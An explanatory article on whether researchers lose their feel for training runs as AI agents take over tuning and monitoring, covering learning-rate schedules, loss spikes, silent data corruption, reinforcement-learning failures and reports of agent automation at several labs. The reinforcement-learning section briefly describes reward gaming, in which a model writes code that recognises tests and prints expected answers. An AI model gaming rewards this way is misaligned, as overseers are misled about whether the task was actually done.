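# Do AI researchers lose their feel for training runs when agents do the tuning?

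## What is a training run, and what does it mean to have a feel for one?

A training run is one execution, from start to planned end, of the process that uses data to adjust an AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Researchers choose the settings, launch the run, watch the measurements for hours or weeks, and decide whether to let it continue. With practice, some of them develop a feel for runs, so that a curve looks wrong to them before they can say why. AI research agents, which plan experiments, edit code, launch runs and read the results with little human input, have begun to take over this work. The worry is that researchers who no longer tune and watch runs will lose the ability to tell a healthy run from a failing one.

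### One run from configuration to final model

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is Hugging Face's unusually full account of how it trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The run used 384 graphics processors for nearly a month, and the model processed 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments into which language models divide text).

The run began from a configuration, a list of the model's architecture, its mixture of data and its hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody chooses before or during the run, as opposed to a parameter, which the model learns. The training program then repeats the same step millions of times. It takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and computes the loss, a number for how badly the predictions fit the text (lower is better). From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter,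 how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Then it moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. (SmolLM3's optimizer, AdamW, also rescales the move for each parameter using past gradients, but the learning rate plays the same part.)

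The learning rate is among the most important hyperparameters, and the easiest to get badly wrong. Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter test model at four rates. At 0.05 the loss rose sharply almost at once and never recovered. At 0.0001 training was stable but much slower than at the two rates in between, which did about equally well. In short trials for SmolLM3 itself, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002, but the team chose 0.0002 because they judged, before seeing the long run, that the higher rate carried more risk of instability.

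Batch size is the amount of data the model processes before each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient and so permits a larger step; a common rule of thumb is to multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when the batch size grows by a factor of $k$. Beyond a certain batch size, the model needs more data in total to reach the same loss. The SmolLM3 team tried batches of 2 to 4 million tokens, saw little difference, and chose 2.36 million because it ran fastest.

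The gradient norm is the overall length of the gradient, a single number that measures how strongly the current batch pushes the parameters to change. SmolLM3's configuration capped it at 1 so that one unusual batch could not change the model too much. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through a run. A team can restart from a checkpoint after a crash or test it while training continues. The SmolLM3 team compared its checkpoints with those of an earlier model at the same stage of training and found a fault that the loss curve had not shown.

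The learning rate usually changes over the run. SmolLM3 held it constant for most of training and lowered it over the last tenth. Before the constant stretch comes warmup, a period in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, typically in a straight line:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max} \times \frac{t}{T_{\text{warmup}}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical warmup lengths of 1–5% of all steps when training a model from scratch and 3–10% when adapting an existing one. Hugging Face reports that most modern language models use a fixed number of warmup steps, such as 2,000, however long the run is.

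Training dynamics are how the loss, the gradients and other measured quantities change over a run, and how the settings affect them. A researcher with a feel for training has an intuitive sense of these dynamics.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The run described so far is pretraining, in which the model starts from random parameters and learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues from a pretrained model on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as model answers to users' questions. It still minimises a loss, so its curves look similar to those from pretraining. Hugging Face notes that fine-tuning runs are short enough for a team to try ideas on the actual model, whereas in pretraining it has to test them on smaller models or less data and hope that the results carry over. A researcher can therefore watch many fine-tuning runs in a year but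 perhaps only one or two large pretraining runs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves because a reinforcement-learning batch may average only a few hundred complete answers, each marked right or wrong, while a pretraining batch averages millions of token predictions, each with a graded score. With 256 independent answers and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone moves the average by about three percentage points from one step to the next, enough to hide a one-point improvement. The model also trains on its own answers, so every update changes what will be scored next. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 logged runs of all three kinds to test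 whether language models can forecast them, and found reward curves so noisy that repeating the last observed value was a strong forecast.

Since reward alone is a poor guide, researchers also watch how far the model has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $\pi$ for the current model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ for those of the starting model. Then

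$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(x) - \log \pi_0(x)\right]$$

which means: let the current model write, and average how much more probable it finds its own output than the starting model would have. If both models agree everywhere the value is zero. If the starting model split its probability evenly between two answers and the current one favours the first by 90 to 10, the value is about 0.37. Some movement is the whole point of training. But a reward that climbs while the KL divergence runs away can mean that the model has drifted into odd outputs that happen to score well. A KL criterion defined 38 of the 100 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

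### Knowledge that people have and cannot fully state

Philosophers and sociologists of science use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person uses in practice but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to *Tacit Knowing*, by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962). His first example was a cyclist who stays upright with no idea, or a quite mistaken idea, of how. Polanyi argued that people rely on many small cues in order to attend to something else, and can report the thing they attend to far better than the cues.

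Polanyi's medical example is closer to reading a training curve. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply it to patients, and a doctor's ability to diagnose keeps improving with practice. Polanyi answered the objection that teachers clearly do pass skills on by arguing that instructions always leave something out, and that a pupil who works it out through effort has discovered something the teacher was unable to say.

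For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser first made in Canada. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. Even that often failed at first, because the people with working lasers did not themselves understand which details mattered. One laboratory failed in trying to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical profile, while another succeeded completely with lengths of aluminium banister rail. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who had seen a working laser mounted a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People with only the circuit diagram,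 which did not show that the capacitor's position mattered, put it on the bench, and this made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

Collins (2001) later studied Russian and Scottish physicists who were measuring how long sapphire crystals ring. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, he defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This includes tricks that people keep to themselves or have no room to print, and details that the expert does not realise need mentioning and the learner does not know to ask about. It also includes things that can only be shown and habits whose importance neither party has noticed. The only mysterious kind is knowledge that nobody can explain, such as how to speak grammatically.

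The same study describes three ways tacit skills become routine: people learn them through contact with others who have them, scientists make them explicit, or somebody packages the procedure so that users no longer need them. Many training procedures are packaged in this way. Hugging Face points out that three generations of Llama models and three of DeepSeek's used the same values for three AdamW settings. A researcher with no feel for those settings has probably lost nothing of value.

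Collins's evidence comes from lasers and crystals, and it applies only partly to training, because code and configurations can be copied exactly and an electrode cannot. But published accounts of training omit much of what went wrong, which is why Hugging Face says it wrote its playbook. The same team calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train more often improve faster. When one of its loss curves looked noisier than before, the difference "rang a bell" with people who had investigated a data-shuffling bug a few years earlier. This is direct testimony from practitioners, but it is one team's recollection and not a measurement of skill.

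### Describing, implementing and anticipating

"Feel" is still a vague word. Zhao and colleagues offer a sharper one by separating three levels at which someone can know a component of training, such as warmup or an optimizer:

- Describing it. The person can explain that warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run.
- Implementing it. The person can write the few lines of code that do this, correctly.
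- Anticipating what it does to a run. The person can say how the curve will move if warmup becomes longer, or if the peak rate doubles.

From here on, "intuition" means the ability to anticipate what a training run will do. A good student can describe warmup after an afternoon's reading, and a coding agent can implement it in seconds, but neither ability shows that anyone can predict how the run will go. Intuition in this sense is only partly tacit, since an experienced person can often state some of what they expect ("a higher peak rate will need a longer warmup") but not the rest. It can also be tested. One task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark is to match two curves from the same group of experiments to the settings that produced them. They gave the task to language models, but a lab could also give it to its staff.

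Suppose a run's learning rate warms up linearly over 2,000 steps, and someone checks the loss at step 100 and finds it almost flat. A novice may conclude that the run has stalled, and stop it or raise the learning rate. An experienced researcher would see from the schedule that the learning rate is only at 5% of its peak, and that the steps so far add up to about two and a half steps at the full rate, so there is little reason to expect much progress. Zhao and colleagues give the same example, noting that a flat loss early in warmup need not mean that training has converged. The experienced researcher would worry if, for instance, the curve were still flat well after warmup ended. A learning rate that is too low also produces a flat curve, so the shape alone is not enough to identify the cause.

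Someone who waits for warmup to finish before comparing two runs can still stop the better one. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained small language models with many combinations of warmup length and peak learning rate. At high peak rates, a run with a longer warmup could be behind one with a shorter warmup after both warmups had ended, but still finish ahead.

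They explain the reversal with a simplified model in which the loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction with curvature $h$, each update at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining loss by $(1-\eta h)^2$. In a steep direction where $\eta h = 1.9$ at the peak rate, each full-rate step leaves 81% of the loss, but a step at half that rate, which the run passes through during warmup, leaves only 0.25%. In a shallow direction where $\eta h = 0.02$ at the peak rate, a full-rate step leaves 96% and a half-rate step leaves 98%, so warmup only slows progress there. A long warmup therefore slows early progress in the shallow directions but removes error in the steep ones that would otherwise linger.

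Experienced people do not all expect the same thing from warmup. In Topollai and Choromanska's experiments, the best runs spent between 23% and 39% of their 128,000 steps on warmup, far above the customary few per cent, while Hugging Face found that lengthening warmup generally made no difference in longer runs. The two findings are probably compatible, since the benefit appears mainly at aggressive learning rates and the SmolLM3 team had deliberately picked a cautious one. Topollai and Choromanska's models also had at most 350 million parameters. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to put too much faith in intuition. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) describes the theoretical foundations of warmup as poorly understood, although practitioners had used it successfully for years, and a rule that nobody can explain can fail unexpectedly. Hugging Face advises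 testing every change, however promising it looks. Intuition helps researchers judge which changes are worth testing and which curves to look at again.

### Two questions about losing it

Researchers have built up such expectations by watching runs whose settings they chose themselves. If agents choose the settings and watch the curves, people who already have the intuition might lose it through lack of use, which psychologists call skill decay. People who enter the field now might never acquire it, which is a failure of skill formation. A lab could have either problem without the other. For example, its veterans could keep their intuition for years while its newer researchers developed none.

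Do experienced researchers lose the ability to anticipate what a run will do once they stop tuning and watching runs, and do newcomers develop it if they never do this work? How much this would matter depends on whether agents can notice a failing run in a person's place, which no forecaster that Zhao and colleagues tested could yet do reliably in advance.

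## What goes wrong in training that experienced researchers learn to notice?

Some training failures throw the loss far off its path within a few steps, and simple software catches them, but others are harder to notice because every standard curve still looks healthy. Most of the evidence on this is direct, since it comes from teams describing their own runs or from experiments that deliberately caused a failure. But none of these teams tested whether experienced people notice more than novices do, so the case that experience helps rests on the teams' accounts of the decisions they made.

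### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss on an otherwise smooth curve. To count spikes, somebody has to decide what "sudden" means. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gave a definition in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on a model with 70 billion parameters. For each step $t$ with loss $y_t$, the team took the median loss $m_t$ over a trailing window of about 1% of the whole run. It then took the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, and computed

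$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}$$

Any step with $z_t > 5$ counts as a spike. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed, so the rule flags losses more than about five standard deviations above the recent baseline. A few extreme losses would raise a mean but barely change a median.

The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training, and they were especially frequent in the first 20%. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the follow-up report, applied the same definition of a spike to a family of newer models. In the one run whose learning rate decayed throughout, 91% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training, but in six runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% did. The team suspects that spikes continued later in those runs because the learning rate stayed constant. A researcher who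 had concluded from K2-V2 that a late spike is a bad sign would have had to relearn when to expect spikes.

One known cause of loss spikes is the optimizer. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients were. If the gradients shrink for a while and then suddenly grow, the estimate lags and the next updates are too large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern before all seven spikes in a 10-million-parameter model, and giving the estimate a shorter memory reduced the spikes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the K2-Horizon runs still spiked with a memory of roughly 20 steps, compared with roughly 1,000 in that experiment.

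Loss spikes can also come from the architecture. Marin, an open project that builds language models in public, took 80,000 training steps to accept that this was the cause in its 32-billion-parameter model, whose loss spiked far more often than that of its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. When the team posted the loss curve, it recalls, some people replied that the run was already doomed, while others whom the team trusted thought it was probably fine. The team itself thought a spike did no harm if the loss recovered quickly and continued along the same path. It lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 and began skipping unusually large updates, which at best made the spikes milder.

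The team then hit what it called the "Bad Spike". The spike was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss never settled back to its old level. Swapping the optimizer and rebuilding its internal state helped for only a few thousand steps. The team then added QK-Norm, a normalisation step inside the attention layers, to the half-trained model. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared. Marin admits it left out QK-Norm through "some hubris", because the 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had both been stable without it. Experience with earlier runs had misled the team about QK-Norm, although it also helped them recognise which spike to take seriously.

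Marin's engineers found that unusually large updates always preceded their loss spikes. The K2-Horizon team tested the gradient norm statistically and found that it helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when each standard deviation of increase (on a log scale) raised the odds of a spike by a factor of 1.8 or 1.9. The team thinks that even this rise may be part of the spike itself. Ten steps is too little notice for someone watching a dashboard to do much. Good design can also make the skill of anticipating spikes less necessary. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models, the largest trained on 17 trillion tokens, that finished training without any loss spikes.

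### Slow drift and divergence

A detector built on a rolling median misses a slow rise, because the median rises too. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a run has 1.25 million steps, so that the window covers 12,500, and the loss hovers around 2.00 with a MAD of 0.01. If the loss jumps to 2.30, then

$$z = \frac{2.30 - 2.00}{1.4826 \times 0.01} \approx 20$$

and the detector flags it at once. Now suppose that the loss instead creeps up by 0.000002 per step. The median of a trailing window reflects the middle of that window, about 6,250 steps ago, so it lags behind the current loss by only 0.0125. A typical step scores below 1. After 200,000 steps the loss stands at 2.40, worse than at the top of the spike, and the detector has flagged nothing. A fixed limit of 2.30 would have caught the drift, but only after 150,000 steps.

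A harmful drift can also begin in another quantity while the loss is still falling. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. They trained two 404-million-parameter models that followed nearly the same loss curve until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to climb steadily. The size of its logits had been growing all along. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities.

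AdamW can slowly push all the logits in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. But models usually train in 16-bit formats that round large numbers coarsely. The common format bfloat16 rounds numbers between 128 and 256 to whole numbers, so logits of 200.0 and 200.4 both become 200 and the two tokens get the same probability, while logits of 1.0 and 1.4 would stay distinct. Chen and colleagues found that a small model failed sooner when they lowered the precision of its last layer. With that layer at 32 bits, the logits still grew but the run stayed stable. The same rise in logits can therefore be a warning in one run and harmless in another, depending on numerical precision. Researchers can raise the precision, penalise large logits, or use a different optimizer for the last layer. These experiments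 used small models and, in many cases, deliberately high learning rates, so they don't show how common the problem is in large runs.

Sometimes the anomaly is a metric that stops changing. Late in K2-V2's run, the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak and the parameter norm, the overall size of the model's parameters, stopped changing. The team took this as a sign that the model had stopped learning, perhaps because the updates had become too small for the number format, and held the learning rate at 1% of its peak from then on. An alarm for sudden jumps would have missed this. In the same run, the gradient norm rose until about halfway and then declined. The team recognized this as unusual because the norm normally rises towards the end, but they reported no harm from it and did not explain it.

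Divergence means that the loss rises and does not come back down. It can happen within seconds of launch, as it did in Hugging Face's test with an excessive learning rate. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, describes an 80-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory that failed under three optimizers, at steps 5, 9 and 14. The gradient norm became infinite while the loss was still flat, one step before it broke down. Any program can check for infinite values, but finding the cause took more thought. Because three different optimizers had failed in much the same way, Foreman blamed 16-bit arithmetic at that model's width rather than poor tuning. A longer warmup and a cap on the gradient norm fixed the problem.

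A run can also diverge without crashing. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss jumped during training and stayed high, and warns that if nobody detects this, training continues but the model never converges.

### Failures in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a run can fail while its reward keeps climbing. In reward gaming, also called reward hacking, the model finds outputs that score highly without doing the task, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. An alarm set for falling reward won't catch this. Researchers find it mainly by reading the model's outputs, and a fast-growing KL divergence is a hint that they should.

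Reward collapse, in which the reward drops and stays down, is easy to see on the training curves, and so is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it nears zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time and has little new to learn from. Researchers usually respond by returning to an earlier checkpoint, lowering the learning rate, or limiting how far the model may move from its starting point.

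Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a failure that none of these curves shows early on. It affects agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The tool's output enters the text that the agent reads, and this often puts the agent in situations where the reference model (the fixed model against which training measures change) would have given a very low probability to what the agent writes next. The training method weights each update by the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's. Dividing by a very small number gives a very large weight. The noise in the gradient estimate $\hat g$ grows with the average of the squared ratio:

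$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{g}] \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $a$ is what the agent writes in situation $s$. As training goes on, more of the data comes from situations after a tool call, and a few enormous weights increasingly dominate the updates.

An invented example shows why averages hide this. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a batch follow a tool call, and the two models agree on everything except a tenth of those tokens. On that 0.1% of the batch, the current model's probability is $e^4$, or about 55, times the reference model's. The average log-ratio, which estimates the KL divergence, rises by only $0.001 \times 4 = 0.004$, too little to see on a noisy curve. Average reward and entropy also barely move, since 99.9% of the tokens are unaffected. But the average squared ratio goes from 1 to about 4, because $0.001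 \times e^8 \approx 3$. Splitting the batch also exposes the problem, since the 95th percentile of the log-ratio is 4 among tokens after a tool call but zero for the whole batch.

Microsoft's engineers made the same split. In their experiments, the 95th percentile kept growing after tool calls and stayed level or fell elsewhere, while loss, reward, entropy and average KL remained steady. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports their explanation. According to Microsoft, the damage has built up by the time the averages move, and engineers often blame the optimizer, but adjusting it delays the failure without reliably preventing it.

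The experiments were small and short, and Microsoft says it designed them for clarity rather than statistical power. It also reports having seen the failure in production but gives no measurements from those runs. The experiments are good evidence that the failure can occur, but weak evidence about how often it does.

### Bad data and faulty hardware

A silent failure is a fault that harms the model while the usual measurements look normal. The Marin team ran into two data problems that came close to this. In one, the training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. The team had seen this pattern when it changed the mixture of training data, but this time it had changed nothing. It already suspected that its lightweight shuffling method was putting related documents together, and a better shuffle removed the shift. A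 spike detector might have flagged the jump, but a rollback would have replayed the same data in the same order.

The other problem appeared in a single benchmark score. Marin's model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did much better when the prompt was formatted differently. This led the team to investigate, and they found that the training data contained the test questions in the second format. Training on a test normally inflates the score, but here it made the model worse at the same questions in the standard format. Hugging Face's team also relied on knowing what to expect. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that SmolLM3 was weaker than it should have been after a trillion tokens, and that the team traced this to identical random seeds across processors and restarted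 the run.

Hardware faults can be even harder to notice. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip computes a wrong result without raising an error. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for this reason, and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. They made the computation deterministic, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Even on the worst machine, the error in a single step never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length. During pretraining, the loss stayed close to the healthy machine's while the parameters drifted away from the healthy machine's. During fine-tuning, most faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy one's, but the loss spiked in some runs, and a few of the spikes ruined the model.

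Silent data corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's count of six interruptions from it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade while others permanently bias later updates, so the size of the first error is a poor guide to the harm. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) built a detector that recomputes the last step when an update looks suspicious, and it worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Foreman's team reruns 50 steps after every update to its training software and requires the results to match a stored baseline exactly. Experience with loss curves would not replace these checks, because the corruption may not show in the curve.

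### What people decided during OPT-175B, and what software decides now

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and later released the engineers' daily logbook (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*). The logbook is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the main decisions.

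Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team estimated that more than 70 further restarts happened automatically. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint, which gave the run a jagged, unplanned learning-rate schedule.

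They also had to judge how far back to go. They had noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the size of the last layer's outputs shot up and the loss scale crashed to zero. The loss scale is a factor by which the program multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't vanish in 16-bit arithmetic. The program cuts this factor whenever the gradients overflow, so a crash to zero means repeated overflow. The engineers picked restart points where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink rather than keep growing.

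Other changes were closer to trial and error. Early in training, the researchers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They tried a simpler optimizer but switched back when progress stalled. Resetting the loss scale helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

Software now makes many of the routine decisions. The K2 Team counted loss spikes with a median-based score, but used a separate live monitor to restart runs. The monitor restarts a run from a checkpoint only if the loss stays above one limit for a whole window of steps and exceeds a higher limit at least once. This rule ignores narrow spikes, which usually correct themselves, and catches wide ones, which the team found sometimes harm the finished model. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the loss had to stay above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceed 1.2 at least once. A looser rule,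 with limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent a message.

Setting these limits requires knowing the normal loss. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase, so a limit of 0.95 made sense. The second phase used different data and still had a loss of 1.01 after 50,000 steps, so if the limits had not been changed, the looser rule would have sent messages about a healthy run.

The monitor also leaves the harder decisions to people. Near step 199,555, the loss of the same model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run repeatedly resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place, until a rollback to step 196,000 got it past that point. A little later it resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a deeper rollback helped. The team deliberately did not program a limit on these repeats, so that repeated failures would send an engineer to look at the checkpoint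 and decide how far to go back. OPT's engineers faced much the same decision in 2021.

Crashes and hangs need less human attention. Foreman describes a job that stopped producing output one Friday evening without an error message. After 30 minutes, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced a machine and relaunched it, with nobody involved. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) also describes recovery from lost machines as nearly automatic, but the team needed weeks of experiments to fix the loss spikes in the same run.

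### What it takes to find each anomaly

The failures described so far fall into three groups according to what a team needs in order to find them.

| What finds it | Anomalies |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule on a standard curve | Wide loss spikes; infinite values; collapse of reward or entropy; a job that has stopped producing output |
| Knowledge of what this run should look like | A small spike that never settles back; a parameter norm that goes flat too early; a shift in training loss with no change of data; a benchmark score or checkpoint far weaker than expected |
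| A check that standard logs do not include | Reward gaming; extreme weights after tool calls; rounding error in the last layer; hardware corruption that leaves the loss unchanged |

The boundaries between these groups move, because once somebody has understood a failure, a programmer can often write a rule to catch it, and noticing it then takes no special skill. Microsoft's engineers wrote such a rule when they changed an open-source toolkit to measure text after tool calls separately. Meanwhile, new architectures, number formats and training methods bring failures that nobody has a rule for yet. If researchers lose their feel for training, the harm should therefore come mainly from the second group and from failures that nobody has met before, where someone has to find a normal-looking curve suspicious before anyone thinks of the right check.

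## How much of the tuning and watching has been handed to agents?

Agents now do much of the routine tuning of small models, and at some companies they also launch experiments, read the logs and fix what breaks. People still decide what the runs should aim for, and in autumn 2026 agents could not yet take over the most important parts of training at Anthropic. All of this evidence concerns AI development itself, but much of it comes from companies describing their own products, and they report what agents do far more often than what people still watch.

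### Tuning before agents

Software took over parts of tuning long before agents existed. In grid search, a researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program trains a model with every combination. This saves the researcher the launching and the bookkeeping, but the number of runs grows quickly: five values for each of four hyperparameters make $5^4 = 625$ runs. Random search instead draws each combination at random from ranges that the researcher sets. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio explained in 2012 why it usually does better. Often only one or two hyperparameters matter much. A grid of 25 runs over the learning rate and some unimportant setting tries only five learning rates, while 25 random draws try 25. The chance that at least one of $n$ random draws lands in the best 5% of the search space is

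$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which passes 95% at about 60 runs, however many hyperparameters there are. The researcher still has to choose the ranges, and if those leave out every good learning rate, more draws won't help.

Bayesian optimisation also chooses which settings to try next. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the loss for any untried setting $x$ and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement,

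$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; L_{\text{best}} - L(x))\right]$$

where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss so far and $L(x)$ is the uncertain loss at $x$. A setting can score well because the model expects a low loss there or because it is very unsure. A researcher who picks the next run by hand weighs much the same things, so this method removed some of the practice in anticipating what a run will do. It left the researcher to decide what to measure and which settings to vary.

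Hyperband, a method from 2016, automates the decision to stop a run early. Suppose it starts 81 runs with different settings and trains each for one unit of time. It keeps the best third and trains those for three units, keeps the best third again for nine, and so on until one run has trained for 81. This takes at most $5 \times 81 = 405$ units, against 6,561 for training every run to the end. But it can stop good runs that start slowly, like the runs with long warmups that Topollai and Choromanska saw finish ahead after trailing. To reduce that risk, Hyperband repeats the process with fewer runs and longer first rounds. Somebody still has to judge how short a trial can be before it stops being informative.

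None of this helps much with a run that takes a month, since nobody can afford 60 of them. Labs therefore tune small models and carry the settings over. The best-known rule for doing so is μP, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed. Normally the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider. Under μP, the program scales each layer's starting values and learning rate with the width, so that the best setting for the small model stays close to the best for the large one. For the hidden layers under an Adam-type optimizer, the rule is

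$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

where $n$ is the width. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 divides the learning rate by 16. A researcher who had learned by experience how far to lower the rate for a bigger model no longer needs to know. The rule can't warn of faults that appear only at full size, though. Foreman's 80-billion-parameter model broke down for a reason connected with its width, which a narrower trial model would probably not have revealed.

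With all these methods, a person lists the settings and the program returns the best values it can find, whereas an agent can change anything in the code.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a short program in which a language model improves the code that trains another, smaller one. Each round has four steps:

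1. The agent edits the training script, in the light of earlier results. It may change a hyperparameter, the optimizer or the architecture.
2. The program trains the small model for no more than five minutes.
3. The program measures the loss on held-out text.
4. If the loss has improved, the agent saves the edited script as the new baseline. If not, it reverts the edit.

Over about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied those to a 24-layer model, and the time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by about 11%.

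A loop like this will keep some changes by luck. Suppose that none of the 700 made any difference and that the loss varied only by chance from run to run. Counting the baseline, attempt $k$ would then be the best so far with probability $1/(k+1)$, and the loop would keep on average

$$\sum_{k=1}^{700} \frac{1}{k+1} \approx 6$$

useless changes. The gain on the larger model is therefore better evidence than the count of 20.

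Karpathy had tuned models by hand for well over a decade and thought this code was already in good shape. The agent found that some of the AdamW settings were wrong, that nobody had tuned the schedule for weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero), and that one group of parameters had no such pull. So persistent search can beat an expert's feel for settings. But the loop scores each change by a single number after five minutes, without needing the training curve. This favours changes that help early in training, whether or not they help later.

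Agents may not be the best tool for tuning hyperparameters. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Zela, 2026) used autoresearch to compare agents with classical tuning methods on the same compute budget. When both could change only a fixed list of settings, the classical methods consistently did better. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had trouble keeping track of the search from one trial to the next. The best results came from a hybrid that gave a language model access to the running statistics of a classical method, and a model with only 0.8 billion parameters was enough. Newer models may have closed the gap, but in early 2026 a lab that only wanted good hyperparameter values could still get them without an agent.

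### What companies report about their own labs

Companies have also begun to let agents monitor training runs. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes how its reinforcement-learning team worked with its M2.7 model. A researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. During the run, the agent follows the metrics, reads the logs, and debugs and fixes the code without being asked. Researchers step in only for critical decisions. MiniMax says that M2.7 can handle 30–50% of this workflow, but doesn't say how it measured that share. If it counted steps, the agent's share of the hours could be much lower or higher.

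The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), adds that M2.7 diagnoses failed training runs on the company's machines on its own. The report says this removes one of the most expensive tasks that still needed people. Researchers also used to learn how training behaves by doing this task. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it similarly said that its researchers had used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the model's own training run.

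Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

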